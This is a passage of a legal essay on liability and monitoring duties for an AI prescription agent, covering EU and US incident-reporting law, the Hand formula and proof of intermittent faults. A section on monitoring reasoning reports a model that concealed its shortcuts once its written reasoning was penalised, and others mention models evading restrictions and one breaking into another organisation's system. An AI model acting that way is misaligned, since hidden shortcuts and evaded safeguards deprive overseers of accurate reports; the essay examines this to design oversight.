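A clinic has far fewer ways to learn about a danger than the developer. It sees its own near misses, but it may go decades without one, and it depends largely on the developer for everything else. The hospital in Yakima acted as a careful deployer should when it asked the Therac-25's manufacturer about its patient's injury. The manufacturer replied that there had been no similar cases, although it knew about the accident in Hamilton. The hospital could hardly have been on notice of accidents that the manufacturer had denied, so the manufacturer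 was responsible for the missing information. Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged a malfunction in Yakima until after later accidents had been explained.

When a developer discloses a danger, some of the responsibility moves to the deployer. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about its Mythos Preview model, records that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. It also records that Anthropic urged early users not to deploy the model unmonitored. A business that read this warning and then let the model run unsupervised would have a poor defence if the model did something destructive.

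A warning about a named pair of medicines is more useful to a clinic than a percentage alone. At 5,000 renewals a year, a rate just under 0.01% could mean one incident every two years, but the clinic would not know what to look for. The more specific the warning, the stronger the case against a clinic that ignores it. But a developer that could have blocked the combination itself should not escape liability just by issuing a warning.

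Developers also need information from deployers, and the law may need to require deployers to report what they see. Suppose a pharmacist at a clinic catches a dangerous dose and reports it, and the developer replies that it has fixed the problem. The clinic can reasonably rely on that answer for a while, since it cannot inspect the agent. If the pharmacist catches a second dangerous dose a month later, the clinic has notice that the repair may have failed and should stop relying on the developer's assurance.

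## What monitoring the law should require

A pharmacist who catches a dangerous dose gives the developer notice, but many wrong doses look right and nobody catches them. A developer that waits for complaints may hear about only a few of its 20 episodes a year. The law should therefore specify how hard a developer must look for failures after release and what it must do when it finds one.

### Duties after sale in American and German law

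Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American case law, makes sellers liable if they fail to give a warning after the sale that a reasonable seller would have given. A reasonable seller would warn if:

- it knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm
- it can identify the people to warn, and they are probably unaware of the risk
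- it can reach them, and they can act on the warning
- the risk is great enough to justify the cost of the warning.

The developer of the prescription agent has a contract with each of its 400 clinics and could quickly email them all, whereas a company that sells lawnmowers through shops often cannot identify its customers. Any dispute is therefore likely to be about the first condition, what the developer knew or should have known.

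The commentary on section 10 considers constant monitoring too burdensome for most sellers, although a seller with grounds for suspicion may have to investigate. Prescription drugs and medical devices are an exception, because courts expect their makers to keep testing and monitoring them after sale. An AI developer that runs the agent on its own servers should be treated like a drug maker, because every renewal passes through its computers, whereas a toaster company doesn't see its toasters after selling them.

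German courts expect more of ordinary manufacturers. Under the duty to observe products, a manufacturer must collect complaints and also look for accident reports and new research. In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice extended this duty to other companies' accessories, in a case about a fatal crash on a Honda motorcycle fitted with another firm's handlebar fairing. By the same reasoning, the developer should watch how its agent behaves with the record-keeping software that clinics connect to it.

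A manufacturer that finds a danger does not always have to fix it. In 2008 the same German court refused to make a manufacturer pay for refitting nursing beds, because a warning was enough to avert the danger. Section 11 of the Restatement makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall, or if the seller starts one and handles it carelessly. These limits make sense when a repair means visiting thousands of beds, but much less sense when one software update would protect every clinic.

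### The EU AI Act's rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers, which it calls "providers", to monitor "high-risk" systems. These include AI in some regulated products and AI that helps decide who gets a job or a school place. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires developers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, with effort proportionate to the risks. According to the Commission's *Recital 155*, this should help developers learn from experience and correct faults in time.

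The European Commission's *Article 26* would require a clinic, as the deployer, to monitor the agent in line with the developer's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the clinic had reason to think the agent presented a risk even when staff followed the instructions, it would have to tell the developer and the regulator and stop using the agent. After a serious incident, it would have to inform the developer immediately, and then the regulator. If it could not reach the developer, it would take over the developer's reporting duties. According to the law firm Freshfields, a developer counts as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours.

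The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the developer to report a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it. The developer must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within ten days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. It must then investigate and take corrective action.

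"Reasonably likely" is a good test for intermittent failures, because the duty applies even if the developer, like the Therac-25's manufacturer, cannot reproduce the fault. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the Commission considers even an indirect causal link sufficient, and gives an incorrect medical analysis as an example. The EU was less careful in its new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which covers systems built for other purposes only if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A similar condition in Article 73 would exclude most intermittent failures.

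A more serious weakness is that Article 73 covers only incidents that cause harm. Suppose one dangerous approval in ten injures a patient, because pharmacists and patients notice the others in time. The developer would then have to report about two incidents a year and could keep 18 near misses to itself, although the near misses are just as informative about the fault. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) adds that the threshold for a serious incident is hard to apply uniformly.

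### Which AI Act duties apply now

None of these duties is binding yet. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the expected start date for the reporting rules. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

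According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the new timetable postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Article 26 and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The timetable does not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Articles 72 and 73, so those articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting too, which seems the only workable reading.

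The Act will not apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date unless its developer significantly changes the design, although developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A developer could therefore sell the same agent for years without any duty under the Act to monitor it. The exemption also gives the developer a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would make the agent safer.

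If the prescription agent counts as a medical device, the Act will add little even after 2028. Article 73 limits reports about medical devices to breaches of fundamental-rights law, since the EU's medical-device rules already require manufacturers to report serious injuries. The company behind the underlying model may already have a separate duty, because another part of the Act has required makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents since August 2025.

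### Incident reporting in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires "frontier developers", the companies that train the most powerful models, to report "critical safety incidents". They must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to Mayer Brown (2025). If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the incidents covered, which include loss of control of a model that leads to injury and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The public can also report incidents.

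Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that this duty applies to all frontier developers, while some of the Act's other duties apply only to large ones. The report can be short. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists its contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The state's attorney general enforces the Act, and IRMI, an insurance publisher, says private individuals cannot sue under it.

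Illinois has also passed a frontier-AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws could be short-lived. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that US Senate negotiators wanted a federal law that would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies.

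The California and New York laws would probably not help the patient who takes a dangerous dose. The company that built the prescription agent is unlikely to be a frontier developer, and one wrong prescription is far from the kind of disaster these legislators had in mind. An incident like the Hugging Face breach is much closer to that kind of disaster. For ordinary malfunctions, Americans depend on negligence law and on rules for particular industries, such as medicine.

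### What a monitor can achieve

Suppose the developer installs a monitor that detects half of all dangerous approvals. With 20 episodes a year, it should detect ten, the first after about five weeks on average. It has about an 8% chance of detecting nothing in three months. The same monitor at a single clinic would take 40 years on average to detect its first episode, so the developer has to pool the results from all the clinics.

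Finding an episode is useful only if someone can then prevent harm. A monitor that checks the dose before the order reaches the pharmacy can stop the error from reaching the patient. One that finds the error the following week is too late for that patient, and how much it helps later patients depends on the cause. If all 20 episodes come from one pair of medicines, the monitor will on average first catch the second episode, and the developer can then block the pair and prevent the other 18. If the errors are random, the developer has no particular trigger to block but would at least learn that it needs a general safeguard, such as a dose limit.

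The developer also has to know that the monitor detects half. The developer can plant dangerous orders among the test cases and count how many the monitor flags, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. It can also run two different monitors. Suppose the first finds ten real episodes in a year, the second finds eight, and four of these are the same. The second monitor found four of the first one's ten, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all episodes, its eight imply a total of 20. This calculation works only if the monitors miss episodes independently of each other. If both are AI models that fail on the same awkward cases, their findings will overlap too much and the developer will underestimate the total.

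### The Hand formula

How much a company should spend on monitoring is a question about reasonable care, and American lawyers often approach it with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke away from its moorings in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, and it sank. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of the accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

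B < P × L.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the right comparison is between a precaution's cost and the expected harm it prevents. Suppose one episode in ten causes £200,000 of harm, the others cause none, and a monitor costing £150,000 a year would prevent half of the harm.

| | Developer | One clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes a year | 20 | 0.05 |
| Harmful episodes a year | 2 | 0.005 |
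| Expected harm a year | £400,000 | £1,000 |
| Harm the monitor would prevent | £200,000 | £500 |
| Cost of the monitor | £150,000 | £150,000 |

The developer should buy the monitor, but the clinic need not. Even having a pharmacist check every order would be hard to justify. Checking 5,000 orders at one minute each would take 83 hours and, at £30 an hour, cost about £2,500 to prevent at most £1,000 of harm. The clinic still owes its patients cheap precautions, such as leaving the free dose warning switched on and telling the developer about near misses.

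The clinics could also share the cost of the monitor through the price they pay for the agent. Each would pay £375, or 7.5p a renewal, which is less than the £500 of harm the monitor would prevent at each clinic. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, give a further reason to look to the developer first, which is that users may be badly placed to judge whether an agent has a defect and may be unable to change the agent if they find one.

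The monitor costs the same however many orders it checks and prevents 10p of harm per renewal, so it is worth buying only above 1.5 million renewals a year, or 300 clinics. It is also worth less where earlier precautions have reduced the risk. If a dose limit has already cut dangerous approvals from 20 a year to five, the monitor would prevent only £50,000 of harm, and the developer could reasonably do without it.

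Nobody knows P without some monitoring. A developer that has never checked might assume 20 episodes a year when there are really 200, in which case the monitor would prevent £2 million of harm. It could find out with a three-month trial costing £37,500. The monitor should find two or three episodes in that time if the yearly total is 20, and about 25 if it is 200. A developer of this size should therefore run at least a trial before deciding that monitoring is too expensive.

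English judges weigh the same factors without using the formula, as they did in *Bolton* and *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, and American juries rarely do the calculation either. The formula is most useful for showing which facts matter and why the developer owes a much greater duty than the clinic.

### Warning, restriction and withdrawal

When the monitor finds a dangerous dose, the developer should first trace the patient, who may still be taking it, and then search past orders for similar errors. Warning the clinics takes almost no effort, so the law should require it after a single confirmed episode, even if nobody yet knows the cause. The warning should describe the order in enough detail for a pharmacist to recognise another like it.

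Once the developer knows what triggers the malfunction, it should restrict the agent's use. If the agent fails on a particular pair of medicines, the developer can send those orders to a doctor and let the agent handle the rest. This inconveniences very few people, while a warning alone would leave 400 clinics to watch for an error the developer could block.

Withdrawal is harder to judge because patients still need their medicine, and on the earlier figures doctors would make five times as many dangerous approvals as the agent. One more episode at the usual rate is therefore no reason to withdraw the agent, but a sudden increase does call for action. With ten detections expected a year, two in the same week will happen by chance nearly once a year, but three in a week should happen only about once in 19 years. A developer that sees three should suspect a bad update or a server fault and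 go back to the previous version without waiting for an explanation. If it has no safe version to go back to, it should have doctors check every order until it knows more.

Article 26 of the AI Act could be too strict if courts read it literally, since every medical system presents some risk. The Act takes its definition of risk from EU product law, under which a product presents a risk if the danger goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. A clinic that has caught one wrong dose cannot judge that alone. It needs the developer's figures for all the clinics using the agent, and if the developer refuses to provide them, the clinic has a good reason to stop using it.

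### The incentive not to look

A company that looks for faults creates evidence that can be used against it in court. Its engineers' reports may show that it knew about a dangerous fault in March and did nothing until June, while a rival that doesn't monitor has no such reports. A lawyer's advice to find out less may therefore protect the company, even though it is bad for patients.

The law's main answer to a developer that does not monitor is constructive knowledge. If a reasonable developer would have had a monitor, a court can treat this one as knowing what the monitor would have found. In the example, the chance that the monitor would have found nothing in a whole year is about 1 in 22,000, so a developer that has been in business for a year can hardly claim that it did not know. The argument is weaker soon after release. The chance that the monitor would have found something is only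 32% by the end of the second week, and it passes 50% during the fourth. A patient injured in the first two weeks would therefore struggle to prove that monitoring would have given the developer notice in time.

Mandatory reporting is of limited use without a duty to look for incidents. California's reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers an incident, and the EU's from when the developer or deployer becomes aware of it. Anthropic did not realise until August 2026 that one of its models had broken into another organisation's system in January, so such a deadline would have started seven months late. Doctors who had to report on Jenner's epilepsy could do so only because he also had to keep seeing them. The AI Act will impose both duties, reporting in Article 73 and monitoring in Article 72, and this is the best feature of its scheme.

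The law can also reduce the legal risk a company faces when it looks for faults in its own system. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, and the state publishes only anonymised totals. American federal courts do not let a victim use a repair made after an accident as proof that the defendant had been negligent, which removes one reason to delay the repair. The law should not go further and keep a company's safety findings out of court altogether, because the injured patient needs those records to prove her case. A sensible compromise would keep the report to the regulator confidential but let the patient's lawyers obtain the underlying logs and test results.

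### Privacy and false alarms

A central monitor for 400 clinics would process the prescriptions of many patients who have no reason to expect it. Article 72 lets developers use data that deployers provide, but it does not override data-protection law. The developer can reduce the intrusion by running the monitor inside each clinic's system and collecting only the data it needs, such as the medicine, the dose and the patient's age and weight. But an engineer who cannot see the doctor's note may never learn that an odd abbreviation caused the error. A reasonable rule would let the developer see the full record only for orders that the monitor has flagged.

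False alarms are probably the greater practical problem. If the monitor wrongly flags just 1% of safe orders, it will produce 20,000 false alarms a year and ten real ones. Each clinic would get about one false alarm a week and a real one every 40 years, and its staff would soon learn to click past them. A central team could review all 20,000 in about 330 hours at a minute each, which is affordable, but its members would still see 2,000 harmless orders for every dangerous one. Planting occasional fake errors would help keep them alert and show how many real errors they were missing. Airports do this with security staff by adding fake images of weapons to the X-ray screen.

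A court should therefore be wary of a developer that says only that it had a monitor. It should ask how often the monitor raised an alarm, who reviewed the alarms and how much time they had. A clinic that ignores its fiftieth false alarm of the year is only slightly careless, and most of the fault lies with whoever designed the alarm.

### Monitoring what a model writes about itself

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can use software to scan it for signs of trouble. This can reveal a problem before any harm occurs. But Gabison and Xian warn that models may deceive their overseers or tell them what they want to hear, which could make monitoring unreliable.

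Google described a related problem in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but this did not mean that it was taking fewer. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

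An agent that simply misreads a dose may also show no sign of trouble in its reasoning. The law should therefore require the prescription developer to compare each dose with a limit that does not depend on the agent's explanation. If the developer also monitors the reasoning, it should avoid training the agent to produce reasoning that passes the monitor. When a developer cites a year of normal-looking reasoning as evidence that it had no notice of the malfunction, a court should ask whether anyone compared that reasoning with the doses the agent approved.

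## How an episode can be proved

A patient needs 5 milligrams of a blood thinner a day, but her pharmacy gives her tablets for a daily dose of 50. She bleeds internally and spends two weeks in hospital. Her clinic uses the prescription agent, so she suspects an episode, but she has to prove it months later, when the agent is working normally.

### Why the fault disappears

Her lawyer's natural first step is to run the renewal again. If the agent gives the wrong dose for her record once in 1,000 tries, 100 reruns will all come out right about 90% of the time, so a developer that reports 100 clean reruns has proved very little. An expert would need about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, which takes little effort if a program checks the doses.

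But the expert needs the same agent and the same input. The developer may have replaced the model twice since the injury. The input includes the patient's medical record as it stood that day, her doctor's notes, and the agent's standing instructions. Unless someone kept both the model and the input, the expert is testing a different case. The clinic and the developer hold whatever survives, and the patient has only the label on the bottle.

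Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce separates two sources of uncertainty. Evidence may be missing because someone destroyed it, tampered with it or never gathered it, or it may exist but the AI is too opaque for anyone to interpret it. The Taskforce expects expert witnesses to fill some of the gaps by experiment. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) explains that these experts could review the prompts and generate different scenarios to test how the AI reached its output, which assumes that somebody kept the prompts.

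Even full records would not always explain why an agent malfunctioned. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, studied imagined accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and classroom robots. They concluded that victims would need an easier burden of proof even if the defendant cooperated and handed over its documentation, training data and logs. One reason is that these systems learn statistical associations rather than causes, so an expert may be unable to say why an input produced a particular output. The patient is therefore much better off under rules that require her to prove what the agent did but not why it did it.

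### Inferring carelessness from the accident

In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from the upper floor of a warehouse and hit a man walking past. He could not say what had gone wrong inside. The court held that a barrel does not normally fall out of a warehouse unless somebody has been careless, so the owner had to explain what happened. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It applies when the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm, such accidents do not ordinarily happen if people take proper care, and nobody knows the actual cause.

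The patient can probably show control if the agent runs on the developer's servers and nobody else touched the order. The second condition is harder to meet, because even a careful developer's agent will sometimes get a dose wrong. Suppose each careful developer's agent makes five dangerous approvals a year and each careless developer's agent makes 20. If half of all developers are careless, they account for 80% of dangerous approvals, and the inference of carelessness is sound. If only one in ten is careless, careless developers account for 20 in every 65, or about 31%, and the accident alone does not make carelessness likely. Judges do not do this calculation, but it shows why the inference gets weaker as more developers become careful.

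A defendant can rebut the inference by giving a plausible explanation that involves no carelessness, or by showing that it took reasonable care. In *Ng Chun Pui v Lee Chuen Tat* (1988), a coach in Hong Kong crossed the central reservation and hit a bus. The driver explained that a car had cut in front of him, and the victims lost because the burden of proving negligence had stayed with them throughout. A driver who proves that he blacked out without warning also avoids liability. A developer could produce its test results and show that it had set a dose limit. Saying that language models are unpredictable should not be enough, since a careless developer could truthfully say the same.

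### The American malfunction doctrine

American product law has a similar rule that does not depend on carelessness. Under section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a jury may infer that a product was defective when sold, without knowing what the defect was, if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from something else. The rule is mainly for products that fail at their obvious purpose, as an agent does when it turns 5 milligrams into 50. American courts have not settled whether software of this kind is a product.

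The victim has to offer evidence against other possible causes. In *Speller v. Sears, Roebuck* (2003), a woman died in a kitchen fire, and her family blamed the refrigerator's wiring. The defendants' experts said the fire had started on the stove. New York's highest court let the case go to a jury because the family's experts had given reasons to rule out the stove. The developer of a prescription system would likewise look for another cause to blame, perhaps a clerk who retyped the order or a doctor who had entered the wrong dose in the notes.

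Defendants also point to years of trouble-free use. In *Barnish v. KWI Building Co.* (2009), a factory's spark detector had worked for years before an accident, and Pennsylvania's supreme court held that such a record weakens the inference that the product was defective when sold. This reasoning makes sense for equipment that wears out, but not for software, because a flaw in software has been there at least since the last update.

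### *Bookout v. Toyota*

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Toyota Camry when, by her account, the car sped up and would not stop. It hit an embankment, injuring her badly and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota said she had pressed the wrong pedal.

Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified for the victims, examined Toyota's source code. He told the jury that a change to a single bit of the car's memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle and leave the throttle open. He also said that the car's safety checks would not reliably catch this. The fault would vanish when the car restarted, so nobody could expect to find it in the wreck. Barr could not show that a bit had flipped in Bookout's car, but the car's long skid marks supported her account that she had been trying to stop.

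Toyota had a credible defense because NASA engineers who studied its cars had reported in 2011 that they found no electronic cause for large unintended throttle openings. The engineers added that this did not prove that no such cause existed. In October 2013 the jury nevertheless found against Toyota and awarded $3 million. The parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

The verdict shows how a victim can win without reproducing the fault, although it does not bind other courts or establish that software caused the crash. The victim's experts showed that the system could fail in this way, and the skid marks made the rival explanation less likely. The patient would also need evidence against the rival explanation, most obviously a log showing that 5 milligrams went into the agent and 50 came out. The patient's experts could learn less from reading the code than Barr did,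 since a language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, but they could run the model thousands of times.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers products marketed after 8 December 2026, addresses the patient's problem more directly. Under Article 9, the developer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The developer can object that a request is unnecessary or disproportionate. If it claims that the evidence contains trade secrets, the court can restrict who sees it. According to the Directive's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, disclosure can include new documents that the defendant has to compile. A court might therefore require the developer to list every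 other order in which the agent multiplied a dose by ten.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the patient but lets her rely on several presumptions, all of which the developer may rebut. The Directive does not specify how the developer can rebut them, so the last column lists the most likely ways.

| What the court presumes | What the patient must show | How the developer might answer |
|---|---|---|
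| A defect | The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Prove by other means that the agent was safe |
| A defect | The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Show that the agent was safe despite the breach |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the harm | Show that the agent correctly followed a doctor's order |
| That the defect caused the harm | The agent was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | Show that another illness caused the bleeding |
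| A defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and what she alleges is likely | Dispute the difficulty, or offer a likelier cause |

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A tenfold overdose of a blood thinner is about as clear. A dose 30% too high for someone with weak kidneys is less clear because doctors might disagree about it, and many episodes will be more like this. The patient must also show that the malfunction caused her injury, so the presumption does not help her if she cannot prove that the agent produced the dose.

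The developer's record of 99,999 correct renewals in 100,000 should not rebut the presumption, just as a brewery could not excuse an exploding bottle by pointing to those that stayed intact. The recitals also allow a court to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The European Union had products such as life-sustaining medical devices in mind, but copies of a program are more alike than two pacemakers are. One patient's successful claim could therefore help every later patient harmed by the same version.

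For less obvious errors, the presumption based on excessive difficulty is more useful. The patient would only have to show that a defect was likely, which is less than many European courts normally demand. She would not have to explain how the agent works, or even how its workings make her case hard to prove.

Missing logs can also count against the developer. Under the recitals, a product that lacks legally required logging breaks a safety rule, so the court would presume a defect. But the AI Act's logging rules do not apply yet, and even when they do, the clinic would have to keep the logs for only six months. Under the Directive, the patient has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known of her injury, the defect and whom to sue. The two periods should match, because otherwise a clinic could lawfully delete the best evidence long before she finds a lawyer.

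These rules cover only claims about defective products, so Article 10 does not help a patient who claims that her clinic was careless. The Commission withdrew a proposal to ease the burden of proof in other AI claims in 2025, as UK Human Rights Blog notes.

### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

English criminal courts have applied the opposite presumption, that a computer was working properly. The Post Office's experience with Horizon shows the risk of doing so. Horizon was an accounting system built by Fujitsu and used in branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters, and some of its bugs were intermittent. In October 2015 the sub-postmistress at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record £8,000 in cash. The screen did not respond, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the money four times. She appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found 112 similar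 cases over five years.

Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts now presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The Post Office had argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. Sub-postmasters who blamed the Post Office's Horizon software for their losses could not prove it. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 of them between 1999 and 2015. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

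The presumption that a computer was working correctly does little harm when a fault is constant, because the accused can demonstrate the fault in court. When a fault is intermittent, the accused needs records of the particular transaction, and in the Horizon cases the Post Office and Fujitsu held those records. The UK government blames the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to question and disclose evidence. Those failures did contribute, but so did the presumption, because it meant that nobody had to check Horizon until a defendant produced evidence against it.

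Reform has been slow. The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In February 2026 the law reform charity JUSTICE backed an amendment that would have let criminal courts admit computer evidence only if it met certain requirements (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). By March, peers were discussing a change to the Criminal Procedure Rules that would leave the presumption in place. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Baroness Kidron asking how somebody harmed by a computer glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. Academics at Probable Futures want software developers and the prosecution to bear the burden of proving reliability.

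The patient's claim is civil, and Mayer Brown says that no such presumption replaced the old rule in civil cases. That may not help her much, because she carries the burden of proof and lacks the records. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster, was in the same position in 2007, when the Post Office won a case against him over a shortfall of about £25,000. The judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to show they were wrong. He could not, and the legal costs bankrupted him.

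### Who should have to produce the records

An accused person who pleads automatism must first produce some evidence of a blackout, partly because he is best placed to know what happened to him. The same reasoning applies to the developer, because only the developer can say which version of the agent was running and what it produced.

The comparison is imperfect because the accused is raising an excuse, while the developer may only be denying the patient's claim, and a defendant who denies a claim does not normally have to prove anything. On the other hand, a developer decides in advance whether its agent will leave a trace, while an honest driver may have no trace of a real blackout. If the full record of a renewal takes up 100 kilobytes, 2 million renewals a year come to 200 gigabytes, which costs a few pounds a month to store.

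The developer should therefore have to produce the records, but it should not have to prove that it was careful. Once the patient shows that her order went through the agent, the developer should supply the input, the output, the agent's version and any later changes to the order. If it cannot, the court should presume that the agent made the error. The developer could rebut that presumption with other evidence, such as the clinic's own copy of the order. A clinic should have to produce only what it held or ought to have kept.

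English law already makes some allowance for missing evidence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a man who had lost his hearing sued a shipping company that had failed to measure the noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's breach of duty has made the claimant's case hard to prove, the judge should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce thinks a court might do the same if a developer should have recorded certain inputs and did not. American federal courts give claimants less help when electronic records are lost. They may presume that the missing data was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it, so routine deletion usually goes unpunished.

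Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general-purpose common law is ready for AI and that new statutes usually do more harm than good. *Keefe* supports the first point, since its rule comes from a case about noisy ships and fits missing AI logs well. But a judge can only react to missing logs after someone is hurt, and *Keefe* does not set the number of years a developer must keep them, which a short statute could do.

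### When the episode is one of several causes

The pharmacist should have noticed a dose of 50 milligrams, but the developer's failure to set a dose limit was also a cause of the harm. Each omission passes the ordinary "but for" test, because the patient would have been safe without it. If both were careless, the patient can recover her whole loss from either.

The developer might reply that the agent's decision, or the pharmacist's mistake, broke the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the injury. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose acts, even deliberate ones, do not usually break the chain. The Taskforce also thinks a developer may owe a duty of care if it should have known that human professionals would struggle to detect its system's errors. A developer that relies on pharmacists to catch mistakes should therefore expect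 them to miss some.

The Taskforce's rule on material contribution applies to a rarer situation. Suppose a faulty update, a clerk's careless entry of a patient's weight and a laboratory's careless test result each add 20 milligrams to her dose, and any excess above 30 milligrams would injure her. Without any one of these errors, she would still have received 40 milligrams too much, so each defendant can say that its own error made no difference. A court can hold all three liable because each materially contributed to the damage. Mills & Reeve describe this as harm that "would have occurred in any event", which is right only if it means that removing any one error would not have prevented the harm, since removing all three would have.

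Neither rule helps when nobody can tell whether care would have prevented a particular episode. Suppose a careless developer's AI has 20 episodes a year, each injuring one patient, and reasonable care would have prevented eight. Each patient has a 40% chance of being one of the eight. None can show that care would more likely than not have prevented their injury, so all 20 lose, although the carelessness injured eight of them. If care would have prevented 15, each patient would have a 75% chance and all 20 might win, including five whom care would not have saved.

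In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, the asbestos case, the House of Lords accepted proof that the defendant had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce suggests that AI's opacity might lead a court to take a different approach to causation here too. Outside mesothelioma, defendants under this rule normally pay in proportion to the risk they created. The developer would then pay each of the 20 patients 40% of their loss, and the total would equal the harm it caused. This result is attractive, but judges have kept the exception narrow, and they should not extend it to a developer's benefit when a log would have settled the matter. If the order still exists, anyone can check whether a dose limit would have stopped it.

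### The patient's case with and without logs

Suppose first that the developer kept full logs, which show that the agent received an order for 5 milligrams and approved 50, and that nobody changed the order afterwards. In England the patient can argue that the developer was careless not to set a dose limit and that a limit would have stopped this order. She does not need to know why the agent failed. In the United States she can use the logs to rule out the clerk and the doctor, and so rely on the malfunction doctrine if the agent is a product. Under the EU Directive she can point to an obvious malfunction. The developer can still contest whether the dose caused her bleeding, and in England it can argue that it took reasonable care.

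Suppose that no logs exist and a clerk sometimes retypes the agent's orders. If clerks make a dangerous typing error once in 25,000 orders and the agent errs once in 100,000, the clerk is four times as likely as the agent to have made the mistake. The patient would probably lose against the developer, because the agent's good record would be evidence that somebody else was at fault. A court that applied *Keefe* could refuse to let the developer benefit from those odds if the developer should have kept logs. In the EU, the patient could try to invoke the presumption based on excessive difficulty, but she would still have to show that a defect was likely.

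In England she might do better to sue the clinic. If the clerk was careless, the clinic is vicariously liable. If the agent was at fault, the clinic may still be liable under the duty that hospitals cannot pass on to others, provided it extends to clinics like hers. She might then win without proving which of them made the error. Mills & Reeve note that a party liable under such a duty can claim a contribution from whoever was at fault. The clinic would then be the one that needs the logs, and it could have required them in its contract with the developer.

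## Who pays when nobody was careless

Good records can also show that the developer was not at fault. Suppose again that reasonable precautions have cut the prescription agent's dangerous approvals from 20 a year to five, and that the developer kept full logs. One of those five approvals is for a woman with weak kidneys. The dose is safe for most adults but far too high for her, and she spends two weeks in hospital. The logs show that the agent made the error and that the developer, her clinic and her pharmacist took reasonable care.

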